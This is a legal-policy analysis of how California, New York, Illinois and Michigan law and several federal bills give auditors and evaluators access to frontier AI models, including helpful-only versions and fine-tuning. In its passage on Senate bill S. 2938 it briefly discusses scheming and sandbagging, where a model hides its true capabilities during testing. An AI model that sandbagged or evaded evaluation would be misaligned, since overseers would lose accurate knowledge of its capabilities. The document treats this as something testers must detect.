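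SB 53's ban on false statements applies even when a company has promised nothing. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the company's models or about how the company manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Suppose a company reports that an outside laboratory found no serious biological risk, but the laboratory had access only to the public product, and the model refused nearly every question. The statement might be literally true, but a reader would conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, even though the laboratory had measured only its refusals. The attorney general would have a good argument that the statement is materially misleading.

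The company could rely on the exception for statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This defence would be weak if the laboratory had warned in writing that refusals had spoiled the test, and stronger if the company had reported the laboratory's own summary in good faith. The company would hardly need the defence if it had written in its report only that outside evaluators "were involved in testing", because that statement is too vague to mislead anyone about the result.

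In either kind of case, someone has to tell the attorney general. Without an audit, no outsider routinely compares a company's files with its promises. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the state to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The outside evaluator would often be the best witness, since it knows which version of the model it received and what it asked for. The July versions of the bill would have barred contracts that prevent organisations that assess catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the attorney general. The final law's whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may therefore hesitate to report a violation, although an employee who arranged the tests could still report it.

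Promises in a framework should be enforceable in New York too once the amended RAISE Act takes effect, because the frameworks there follow California's. Davis Polk describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will share enforcement with the attorney general, and Pozza and colleagues note that it can make rules. If its powers extend to the content of transparency reports, the office could require companies to say whether evaluators had a helpful-only version, whether they could fine-tune it, and what the company refused. Such a requirement would restore most of what California removed from its disclosure rule in 2025, but a company could still give evaluators only the public product.

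## State laws and bills that require an outside audit

Illinois has enacted the yearly outside audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Much of the act follows California's SB 53. It covers companies of the same size, which must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. Starting January 1, 2028, they must also hire an independent third party to audit them every year.

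An auditor in Illinois can find a company's broken promise in its files, whereas California and New York have to rely on someone reporting it. But the auditor may never get to test the model. The Illinois act doesn't mention helpful-only versions, and it mentions fine-tuning only to count the computing power used in training. An auditor who wants to run tests has to rely on general wording in Section 10(d), which entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit.

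### What the Illinois auditor has to judge

The act requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Some descriptions of the law make the audit sound like a test of the technology. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to "independent inspections of AI systems", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models".

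The enacted text limits the audit to "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from internal use and the ban on false statements. The main rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor can therefore claim only the access needed to audit Section 10. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both describe the audit more broadly, as covering the whole act.

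The auditor's report must describe whether the company "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the model is. Cooley expects AI audits to verify "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", but Section 10 doesn't require this. The framework must describe how the company reviews its mitigations, and the auditor checks whether the company did what it described. A company that followed its framework carefully but reached the wrong conclusion could therefore pass the audit.

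The company chooses and pays its auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms have that experience yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to gain it.

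### Whether a model is a "material"

The auditor must have access to at least the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The clause includes the words "but not limited to", so on a broad reading access could extend to the model itself. The requirement for technical expertise also suggests that the drafters expected auditors to do more than check paperwork.

Most of the other wording, though, suggests that "materials" means records rather than the model. The clause's only example of materials is documents. The company may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", which fits files better than a model, although a company could also forbid an auditor to copy weights. The auditor's report must describe "the nature of the information reviewed". The act's definition of "deploy" refers to "making a frontier model available to a third party",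 and the drafters could have used those words in the audit clause if they had wanted auditors to get the model.

An auditor therefore has a weak claim to the model as a routine part of the audit. Test results, transcripts, training logs and contracts with outside laboratories count as materials on any reading. A clause that clearly covers models would be easy to write. A proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give independent evaluators "access to the developer's most capable models" as well as unredacted reports. Even that wording doesn't specify a version without safeguards.

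### When testing would be "reasonably necessary"

If a model can be a material, the auditor still has to show that access to it is reasonably necessary to meet the auditor's obligations under Section 10(d). Because the standard is "reasonably" necessary, it should be enough that a competent auditor would need the item to reach a well-founded conclusion. The auditor doesn't have to prove that the audit would be impossible without it. As in the invented clause at the start, the company's own opinion isn't decisive.

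An evaluator gets much more from the phrase in that clause, where it applies to access to a model version without safety mitigations. In Illinois, it applies to what someone needs to judge compliance, and records are usually enough for that.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every major release it will test a helpful-only version of the model on 100 hacking tasks, and that it will add stronger safeguards if the model solves more than 50. The files contain the transcripts, a record of which checkpoint the company tested, and a score of 31. The auditor can confirm these without access to the model. A new test with better prompts might raise the score to 55. That would show that the company's test was weak, but the company would have broken its promise only if the framework also required a certain standard of elicitation.

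The auditor has a better argument if the files contain only the final score. The company could answer that the auditor should report the missing records. But Illinois doesn't require companies to keep detailed test records, so their absence may not be a violation, and the auditor still has to describe whether the company substantially complied. Rerunning some of the tasks on the stored checkpoint may be the only way to find out. Even then, the company could offer to run them itself while the auditor watches, and that would probably satisfy the clause.

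The ban on false statements gives the auditor another possible reason to test. Suppose a company has said publicly that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon. The most direct check would be to ask biology questions of a version that doesn't refuse them. However, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor mainly needs to know what the company had found when it made the statement. The company's records would usually show this better than a new test.

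### If the framework promises unmitigated testing

As in California, a specific promise of access in a company's framework can be enforceable even though the act itself doesn't require that access. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will receive a helpful-only version of a model and may fine-tune it on its own examples, but then supplies only the public product. The attorney general can seek a penalty, but the laboratory can't sue because the act creates no private right of action. The auditor should discover the breach and must describe it if it is material.

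The auditor would still work mostly from records. To check the promise about fine-tuning, it would need the training data, settings and logs, which show whether the laboratory chose the examples and how long the training ran. These records are easy to defend as reasonably necessary.

An auditor could most easily justify access to the model itself if it were unclear which version the laboratory had received. For example, if a third of the laboratory's transcripts ended in refusals, the company might have supplied the public model by mistake, or the helpful-only version might have refused more than expected. The auditor could reasonably ask to run a few dozen prompts on the stored checkpoint. It is much harder to think of a compliance question that the auditor could answer only by training the model on its own data. One might arise if the framework promised that outsiders could reproduce a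 fine-tuning result and the company had deleted the fine-tuned version.

SB 315 makes it fairly easy for a company to avoid these questions by promising less. Several bills from 2025, including an earlier version of California's SB 53, required auditors to report any passage too unclear for them to judge compliance. SB 315 does not, so a company that promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate" could get a clean report. A company can also withdraw a specific promise by changing its framework, as companies can in California.

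### Security protocols and the definition of "deploy"

The company may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These may include restrictions on notes and copying, confidentiality rules, and a requirement to review materials on the company's premises. The protocols can limit how the auditor sees the materials, but the company can't use them to withhold necessary material because it is sensitive.

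The act doesn't require the protocols to be reasonable, though, so a company could make access very inconvenient. A complete ban on notes would make a long technical audit nearly impossible. The auditor could reply that it can't meet accepted auditing standards on those terms. The act also implies that auditors will take notes, since it exempts their "work papers, notes" from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

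The same protocols would weaken the objection that testing the model is a security risk. An auditor could query a helpful-only version at the company's offices, under a confidentiality agreement and without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions for outside evaluators.

The act requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new model, but its definition of "deploy" excludes supplying a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of researching, developing, or evaluating" it. A company can therefore give a laboratory a helpful-only version months before release without having to publish a report at that point. This removes another possible objection to granting access but doesn't require companies to grant it.

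### Who sees the unredacted audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which helps administer the act. DLA Piper says that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, and the enacted text supports this reading. Cooley says that the company provides "the audit report" to both offices, which could suggest the full version.

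One Illinois provision gives both offices access to the report "upon request", but only "with redactions". The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, had a very similar sentence that gave the attorney general the "unredacted" report on request. The two audit clauses also match closely elsewhere, so the Illinois drafters probably started from California's text and changed this point deliberately.

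SB 315 also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices. The exemption would cover a report that a company hands over voluntarily, for example, but it doesn't entitle the offices to one.

The company may redact only what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit. Details of a helpful-only model's answers about weapons would qualify for redaction. A sentence stating that the company refused to show the auditor its test transcripts normally wouldn't, because it discloses only the refusal. The attorney general could challenge an excessive redaction but would have to do so without seeing the redacted text.

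### What a refusal could cost

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations involving audits and frameworks, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The emergency management agency can impose separate penalties, but only over companies' required yearly disclosure statements and fees.

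The violations that carry a penalty include failing to have a third party perform the audit "as required by subsection (d)", but not refusing an auditor's request for materials. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials doesn't meet that requirement. That argument is strong if the company withheld most of its test records, but much weaker if it provided all of them and refused only to let the auditor rerun tests on the model.

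In practice, the auditor has more influence through the report, which must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must also sign to certify the results. If the company refuses the auditor something important, the auditor can record the refusal or decline to certify. The company can hire a more accommodating auditor the following year, but it would still have to publish the first report.

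A company could also replace the Illinois audit with an audit under federal law. If the state agency designates a federal law with equivalent rules, including an outside audit at least as strict, a company can declare that it will comply with that law instead. The auditor's access would then depend on the wording of the federal law.

### Michigan's report on capability without safeguards

Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668*, as introduced on June 24, 2025, has a similar audit clause. The company must give its yearly auditor "all materials produced to comply with this act" and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The auditor assesses whether the company followed its own safety protocol, whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge, and whether the company broke the rules on false statements and redactions.

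The bill requires a company to find out more about its models than Illinois does. At least every 90 days, the company must publish a report on each type of critical risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each type, it must identify which of its models would pose the highest risk "if deployed without adequate safeguards and protections" and assess that model's relevant capability. The requirement covers models "whether deployed or not", including those the company uses only internally. The company can omit the assessment if nothing has changed since the previous report.

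Suppose a company's public model solves 5 of 100 biology problems because it refuses most of them. Without refusals, it would solve 40, and an unreleased model would solve 65. The company has to report on the unreleased model, and the relevant figure is 65. If it has only tested versions that refuse, it doesn't know this figure and may report on the wrong model. The duty therefore gives the company a strong reason to test an unmitigated version of every model that might be its most dangerous.

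It doesn't quite force the company to do so. An "assessment" could be an estimate based on jailbreaks or on harmless questions from the same field. The ban on false statements covers only those made "knowingly", which favours a company that has avoided finding out. The phrase "without adequate safeguards" is also slightly ambiguous, because it could describe a model with weak safeguards or one with none. Since the company has to find the highest risk, it makes sense to assess the version with no safeguards.

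The requirement relevant to fine-tuning is in the safety protocol, which must describe how the company's tests account for the possibility that someone could misuse or modify a model, or run it with more computing power. The company could do the fine-tuning itself, as under the similar rule in New York's original RAISE Act, or explain why it considered such a test unnecessary.

These duties give outsiders information but no copy of the model. The company must keep its tests and results for five years, in enough detail "for qualified third parties to replicate the testing". A laboratory with those records would know which questions to ask and how to score the answers, but it couldn't repeat the test without the model, which the bill doesn't require the company to supply.

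The record-keeping duty is the part of the Michigan bill that helps the auditor most. The company must keep the test records to comply with the bill, so the auditor gets them automatically and doesn't have to show that they are reasonably necessary. The duty also makes it harder to argue for access to the model. If records are missing in Illinois, rerunning the test may be the only way to check a result, whereas in Michigan the missing records would themselves be a violation that the attorney general could pursue.

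Michigan's sanctions are also better suited to enforcing the access clause. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of the section containing that clause and ask a court to order the company to comply. The attorney general could also inspect the unredacted audit report.

An Illinois bill introduced four months earlier has almost the same wording. The February 18, 2025 version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), or HB 3506, contains the "reasonably necessary" access clause, the requirement to report on risk without adequate safeguards, and the duty to keep replicable test records. Illinois eventually enacted an audit requirement through SB 315, which omits the reporting requirement and the record-keeping duty.

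### California's SB 1047 and later modification of a model

SB 1047 came closest to covering both unmitigated models and fine-tuning, but it did so in its testing rules, not its access clause. The legislature passed it in late August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

The enrolled version, the one sent to the governor, required a company to write a safety protocol before it began training a large model. The protocol had to describe "in detail" how the company's testing assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". A company would therefore have had to explain how it tested for the risk that someone might remove a model's refusals or train it further. The natural way to test for this is to modify the model in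 these ways and test the result.

The bill also required the testing procedure to take "reasonable care" in evaluating whether the model, or modified copies of it, posed an unreasonable risk. The procedure had to be one that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate", so a company could have given its safeguards some weight. But it could hardly have relied on them alone, because the same protocol had to address their removal.

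From 2026, SB 1047 would have given a yearly auditor access to "unredacted materials as necessary" to carry out its obligations. The word "unredacted" suggests documents even more clearly than the Illinois wording does, because models aren't redacted. But the auditor would have had a harder question to answer. In the hacking example, a score that rises from 31 to 55 with better prompts would not necessarily be a breach in Illinois, but under SB 1047 it could have been evidence that the company hadn't tested with reasonable care. An auditor could therefore have argued more convincingly that it needed to try the model, if it could first show that "materials" included the model.

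SB 1047 also required auditors to follow regulations that a state agency would issue, and those regulations might have specified when an auditor should receive a model. SB 315 refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which for now offer little guidance on a helpful-only version.

| Point | SB 1047 (enrolled 2024, vetoed) | HB 3506 and Michigan HB 4668 (as introduced, 2025) | Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) |
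|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's access | "unredacted materials as necessary" | All materials produced to comply, and others "reasonably necessary" | "all materials reasonably necessary" |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the developer's duties, including reasonable care in testing | Compliance with the company's own protocol, unclear passages, false statements and redactions | Compliance with Section 10 and internal controls |
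| Report on capability without adequate safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Test records that allow replication | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attorney general's access to the unredacted audit report | On request | On request | No explicit right |
| Highest civil penalty for developers | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

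None of these four texts gives an auditor or evaluator a right to a helpful-only version of a model or to fine-tuning access. They differ mostly in how much an outsider can learn from the company's own tests.

### Other bills in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly also considered HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, whose synopsis as introduced includes third-party audits. The bill would have required a company's safety plan to describe "in detail" how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, while SB 315 requires the company to describe only how it "approaches" this. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Its rules on safety plans and releases don't mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning access. Under both HB 4705 and SB 315, supplying a model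 for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

California enacted two laws about auditors in 2026, which Newsom signed on September 9. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

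According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law requires anyone conducting a covered AI audit on or after January 1, 2029 to register with the state first, and it requires registered auditors to meet independence standards.

SB 813 became less ambitious as it moved through the legislature. The June 16, 2026 version, which the California Assembly committee analysed, defined a "covered audit" to include assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard". Such a standard would have covered the model's safety and foreseeable misuse, and testing an unmitigated version would have been an obvious way to assess both. The final law defines an audit as an examination of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which is much closer to the Illinois audit.

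The final law leaves one opening for testing helpful-only and fine-tuned versions of a model. An organisation that applies for the designation must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, which could include such tests. If the state accepts them, they might gain some standing as good practice. A developer that voluntarily undergoes an audit under the state's standards can cite it in a lawsuit over harm caused by its model, where the audit is relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a modest reason to cooperate, but an approved organisation would still have to persuade them to hand over the model.

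Other states may follow. DLA Piper reports that a recent Virginia law, SB 384, orders a study of independent verification organisations. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

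## Access terms in US federal proposals

Illinois lets a company replace its state audit with an equally strict federal one, but Congress has not yet required such an audit. The closest proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would give outside reviewers more access than any current state law does and stop states from writing stronger access rules. It doesn't mention helpful-only versions and mentions fine-tuning only in definitions and in a rule on emergency orders. A Senate bill from 2025 would go further by letting a federal department demand a model's weights. For now, government testers get only what companies agree to supply.

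### From a discussion draft to a bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft to collect comments before a formal introduction. Its rules on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day and no later action.

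On November 30, Stanton (2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

Under the June draft (text of June 2), a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue had to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The draft calls these auditors "independent verification organizations", the term California uses in SB 813. The FRONTIER Act (text of July 22) creates two tiers instead:

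- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier continuously assesses whether the company's safety measures are good enough and reports at least every six months.

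The duty to hire a verifier does not start until a year after the department licenses the first one with capacity to take on work, so it never starts if no organisation qualifies.

### Whether a verifier may use the model

Under section 5(e), a very large developer must promptly give its verifier "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The yearly auditor gets nearly the same access, while in Illinois the auditor gets only "materials". An auditor with access to staff and systems can ask which version of a model the staff tested and may be able to watch a test run.

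Neither list mentions the model. A verifier could argue that "systems" includes it, but another clause refers to changes in a company's "model, system, or operations", which suggests that a model and a system are different things.

The verifier has a better argument in section 9, which bars states from requiring a developer to give outside assessors "an AI model", its weights, its training data "or other technical materials". The word "other" implies that a model is a technical material, so the "materials" in section 5(e) should include models. The company could reply that the drafters could have named models in section 5(e) but did so only in the limit on states. Courts often presume that a word keeps its meaning throughout a law, but they also presume that an omission is deliberate, so a court could side with either party.

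The sponsors' summary of the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes the auditor's right as "sufficient access to company materials". This wording favours the company because it suggests files rather than the model itself. The Commerce Department could resolve the question, because the bill tells it to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include testing a helpful-only version of the model.

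### When an unmitigated version becomes necessary

If "materials" includes the model, a licensed verifier has a much stronger claim to a helpful-only version than an auditor in Illinois. The verifier must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is hard to judge without knowing what the model can do.

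In the earlier hacking example, the company measured a score of 31 and kept its promise, although better prompts would have pushed the score past the threshold for stronger safeguards. A licensed verifier would have to ask whether 31 was a fair measurement, because the company chose its safeguards based on it. If the transcripts show poor prompting, the obvious way to check the score is to run a new test on the helpful-only version. The yearly federal auditor, who only checks compliance, would be in much the same position as the Illinois auditor.

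The bill also gives a verifier some basis for requesting fine-tuning access. It defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a company's "storage" of a model, which is dangerous mainly because someone might steal the weights and fine-tune them. The bill also lists releasing weights and "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" as examples of changes that call for a new risk assessment. A verifier assessing such a change would want to know how easily training removes the model's refusals. But the company could offer to run the training itself and hand over the results, as it could under the EU Code. Those results clearly count as "information" under the clause, and it is harder to argue that an interface for training the model on the verifier's own data does.

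Licensing could strengthen a verifier's case for fine-tuning a model. Applicants must submit a plan with their proposed benchmarks and methods, and the department may license an applicant only if every element of the plan is adequate. If the department approved a plan that included fine-tuning, a company would have trouble arguing that fine-tuning wasn't reasonably necessary. Verifiers may also subcontract to specialists, who "stand in the place of" the verifier, so a biology laboratory could run the tests without its own licence.

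### If the company refuses

The June draft let companies impose "access limitations" on auditors if these were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A company could have cited this provision to withhold a helpful-only version of its model. The FRONTIER Act drops "access limitations" and leaves only security protocols and confidentiality requirements. A company can make the verifier work on its premises, but it would have trouble citing secrecy to withhold something the verifier needs.

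Protocols for the yearly auditor may protect business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety, but those for the licensed verifier may protect only business information. A company that wanted to restrict who could read a helpful-only model's answers about weapons would have to defend the restriction as protecting its trade secrets. This limit looks like an oversight, and it matters because the licensed verifier is more likely than the auditor to get such a model.

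Refusing access is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to grant access, which would help the verifier more than a fine. The Illinois act doesn't penalise a refusal directly.

The verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report, which goes to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The verifier also has a reason to insist on good access, because the department must revoke its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the company chooses among the licensed verifiers and can look for an undemanding one.

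### Testing by the Department of Energy

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

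The bill would require developers to provide, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", which may include the model's code, training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Naming the weights avoids the dispute over whether a model counts as a material. The bill doesn't mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning, but a department that holds the weights can fine-tune the model on any data, including data that trains it not to refuse requests.

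The programme's tasks would help the department show that it needs the weights. The programme's tests must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques expected in the real world. It must also collect data on the likelihood of "scheming behavior", which the bill defines to include an AI system "hiding its true capabilities", known as sandbagging. Detecting sandbagging is one of the main reasons to fine-tune a model during testing.

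| Part of the access clause | FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each year | Continuous assessment | Request from the Secretary of Energy |
| Recipient | Auditor the company chooses | Licensed organisation the company chooses | Department of Energy |
| Object of access | Materials, records, staff, systems and other information | The same, with materials unredacted | Materials and information, possibly including weights |
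| Qualifier | "reasonably necessary" | "reasonably necessary" | "necessary to carry out the program" |
| Exit | None | No licensed organisation with capacity | None |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment |

The main objection to S. 2938 is security. The department could collect the weights of every leading American model, and the bill doesn't specify how it must protect them. Testing the models on the companies' own servers would avoid the need to collect weights, and the bill's phrase "may include" can be read to allow this.

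The bill could also hinder other evaluators. It defines deployment as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer" and, unlike the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois act, makes no exception for evaluation. A company that hadn't yet complied with the department's requests might therefore break the law by letting an outside laboratory test its model.

### The voluntary route

The federal government currently relies on companies' consent for access to their models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The EU Code's period is similar in length, at 20 business days, but it is a minimum for most tests rather than a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary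 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

The White House finalised a framework for this testing in August but hadn't released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders couldn't determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

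As long as the framework is secret, the public can't check whether it provides for access to a helpful-only version or for fine-tuning access. Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse. Even so, an evaluator outside government can't cite an unpublished text as precedent.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The June draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it, but would not have given it the power to demand a model. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request, but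 not the model.

In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

### What Anthropic proposes

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), one of two outlines for federal law that Anthropic has published, proposes that each frontier developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review its evaluations and risk reports. It adds that governments and industry should ensure that evaluators have "sufficient access to frontier models". This wording is a weak basis for an access clause because it assigns the task to governments and industry in general and doesn't specify which version of a model would be sufficient.

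In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed five principles as a basis for possible legislation (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the development of the most advanced models. The embedded evaluators would get "employee-like access", which the EU's AI Office is also considering. Anthropic has voluntarily committed to providing this access and says it has begun working with embedded evaluators.

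That phrase doesn't name helpful-only versions or fine-tuning, but it could cover both, since Anthropic's researchers use helpful-only versions in their own tests. It is unclear which employee the evaluator should be compared with, because a safety researcher may be able to fine-tune an unreleased model while someone in sales probably can't. The EU's implementing regulation is clearer because it refers to "all levels of access granted to employees". A statute based on Amodei's outline would also need to specify whether embedded evaluators can switch off the blocking classifiers that Anthropic now requires in external evaluations.

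### Choosing who receives access

The proposals differ most on who should do the testing. A government tester doesn't depend on the company for its next contract and can work with classified information about weapons, but its capacity is limited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation before release but lets the company release the model if CAISI misses a deadline, so the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's staffing. The institute also points out that with roughly five leading companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

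Licensed private verifiers can draw on more expertise than a government department, and a company may be more willing to trust them with its weights. The government can also check their methods and finances in advance. But under the FRONTIER Act, the company still picks the verifier. Anthropic's June plan would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would especially help with access, because an evaluator could insist on a helpful-only version of the model without fear of losing the job to a less demanding competitor.

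In the yearly federal audit, the company picks an auditor who needs no license. This kind of auditor is the easiest to arrange and has the least bargaining power. The arrangement is acceptable for checking records but poorly suited to testing dangerous capabilities. A government tester with the legal right to demand model weights is in the strongest position to do that testing, provided it has enough staff to use them.

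### How preemption could displace state duties

The June draft would have preempted state laws by barring states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the three state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea.

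States could have kept parts of their laws, because the draft exempted rules on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. A transparency report due when a company releases a model arguably fits that exemption. The Illinois audit would fit less easily, since much of what the auditor examines happens during development.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a narrower range of subjects but has no end date. States may not "adopt or enforce" rules on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers.

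The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case California's SB 53 would stay in force. It could also mean obligations beyond the federal ones, in which case much of SB 53 might not stay in force. Illinois's audit requirement would be hard to classify even under the first reading, because the state has already enacted it but companies don't have to comply until 2028.

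On either reading, section 9 would invalidate a future state law that gave evaluators a helpful-only version or fine-tuning access, because it expressly covers duties to provide access to a model or its weights for an assessment. It would also block Michigan's proposed report on what models could do without adequate safeguards. However, the FRONTIER Act would give reviewers of the largest companies broader access than any state now does. According to The Decoder, Anthropic holds that Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as strict. The Act probably meets that test on access today, but it would also stop states from adopting stronger access terms, even though its own access clause doesn't mention the model.

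States would keep control over their own purchases because the bill exempts rules on the "procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". A state could therefore refuse to buy a model unless the developer had let an outside evaluator test a helpful-only version. The exemption does not exclude purchasing rules that affect how a developer tests its models, though a developer might object that such rules amount to regulation.

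## Model legislation and proposed access standards

Two detailed American proposals, a draft statute from 2025 and a blueprint from 2026, grant external evaluators neither helpful-only versions nor fine-tuning access, even though policy groups and scholars don't have to bargain over an access clause as members of Congress do to pass a bill. The clearest wording on such access is in METR's template for companies' own safety frameworks.

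### Model acts and blueprints

On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model law called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. It would have created a federal agency and required permits for AI systems of "high concern". In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi describes separate permits for hardware, training, holding a model's weights and deployment. The agency could have required "third-party evaluations and audits" as a condition of a permit. As thezvi summarises it, this condition doesn't specify which version of the model an evaluator would test, so the agency would have had to decide. It could easily have enforced its decision by denying permits to developers that refused.

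The permits could also have hindered evaluators. A permit to hold weights covered only one set of weights, and thezvi assumed that fine-tuning would need a permit too, so a laboratory that wanted to train a model on its own data might have had to apply for one. A licensing law therefore needs an exception for evaluation, like the one in the Illinois act's definition of "deploy".

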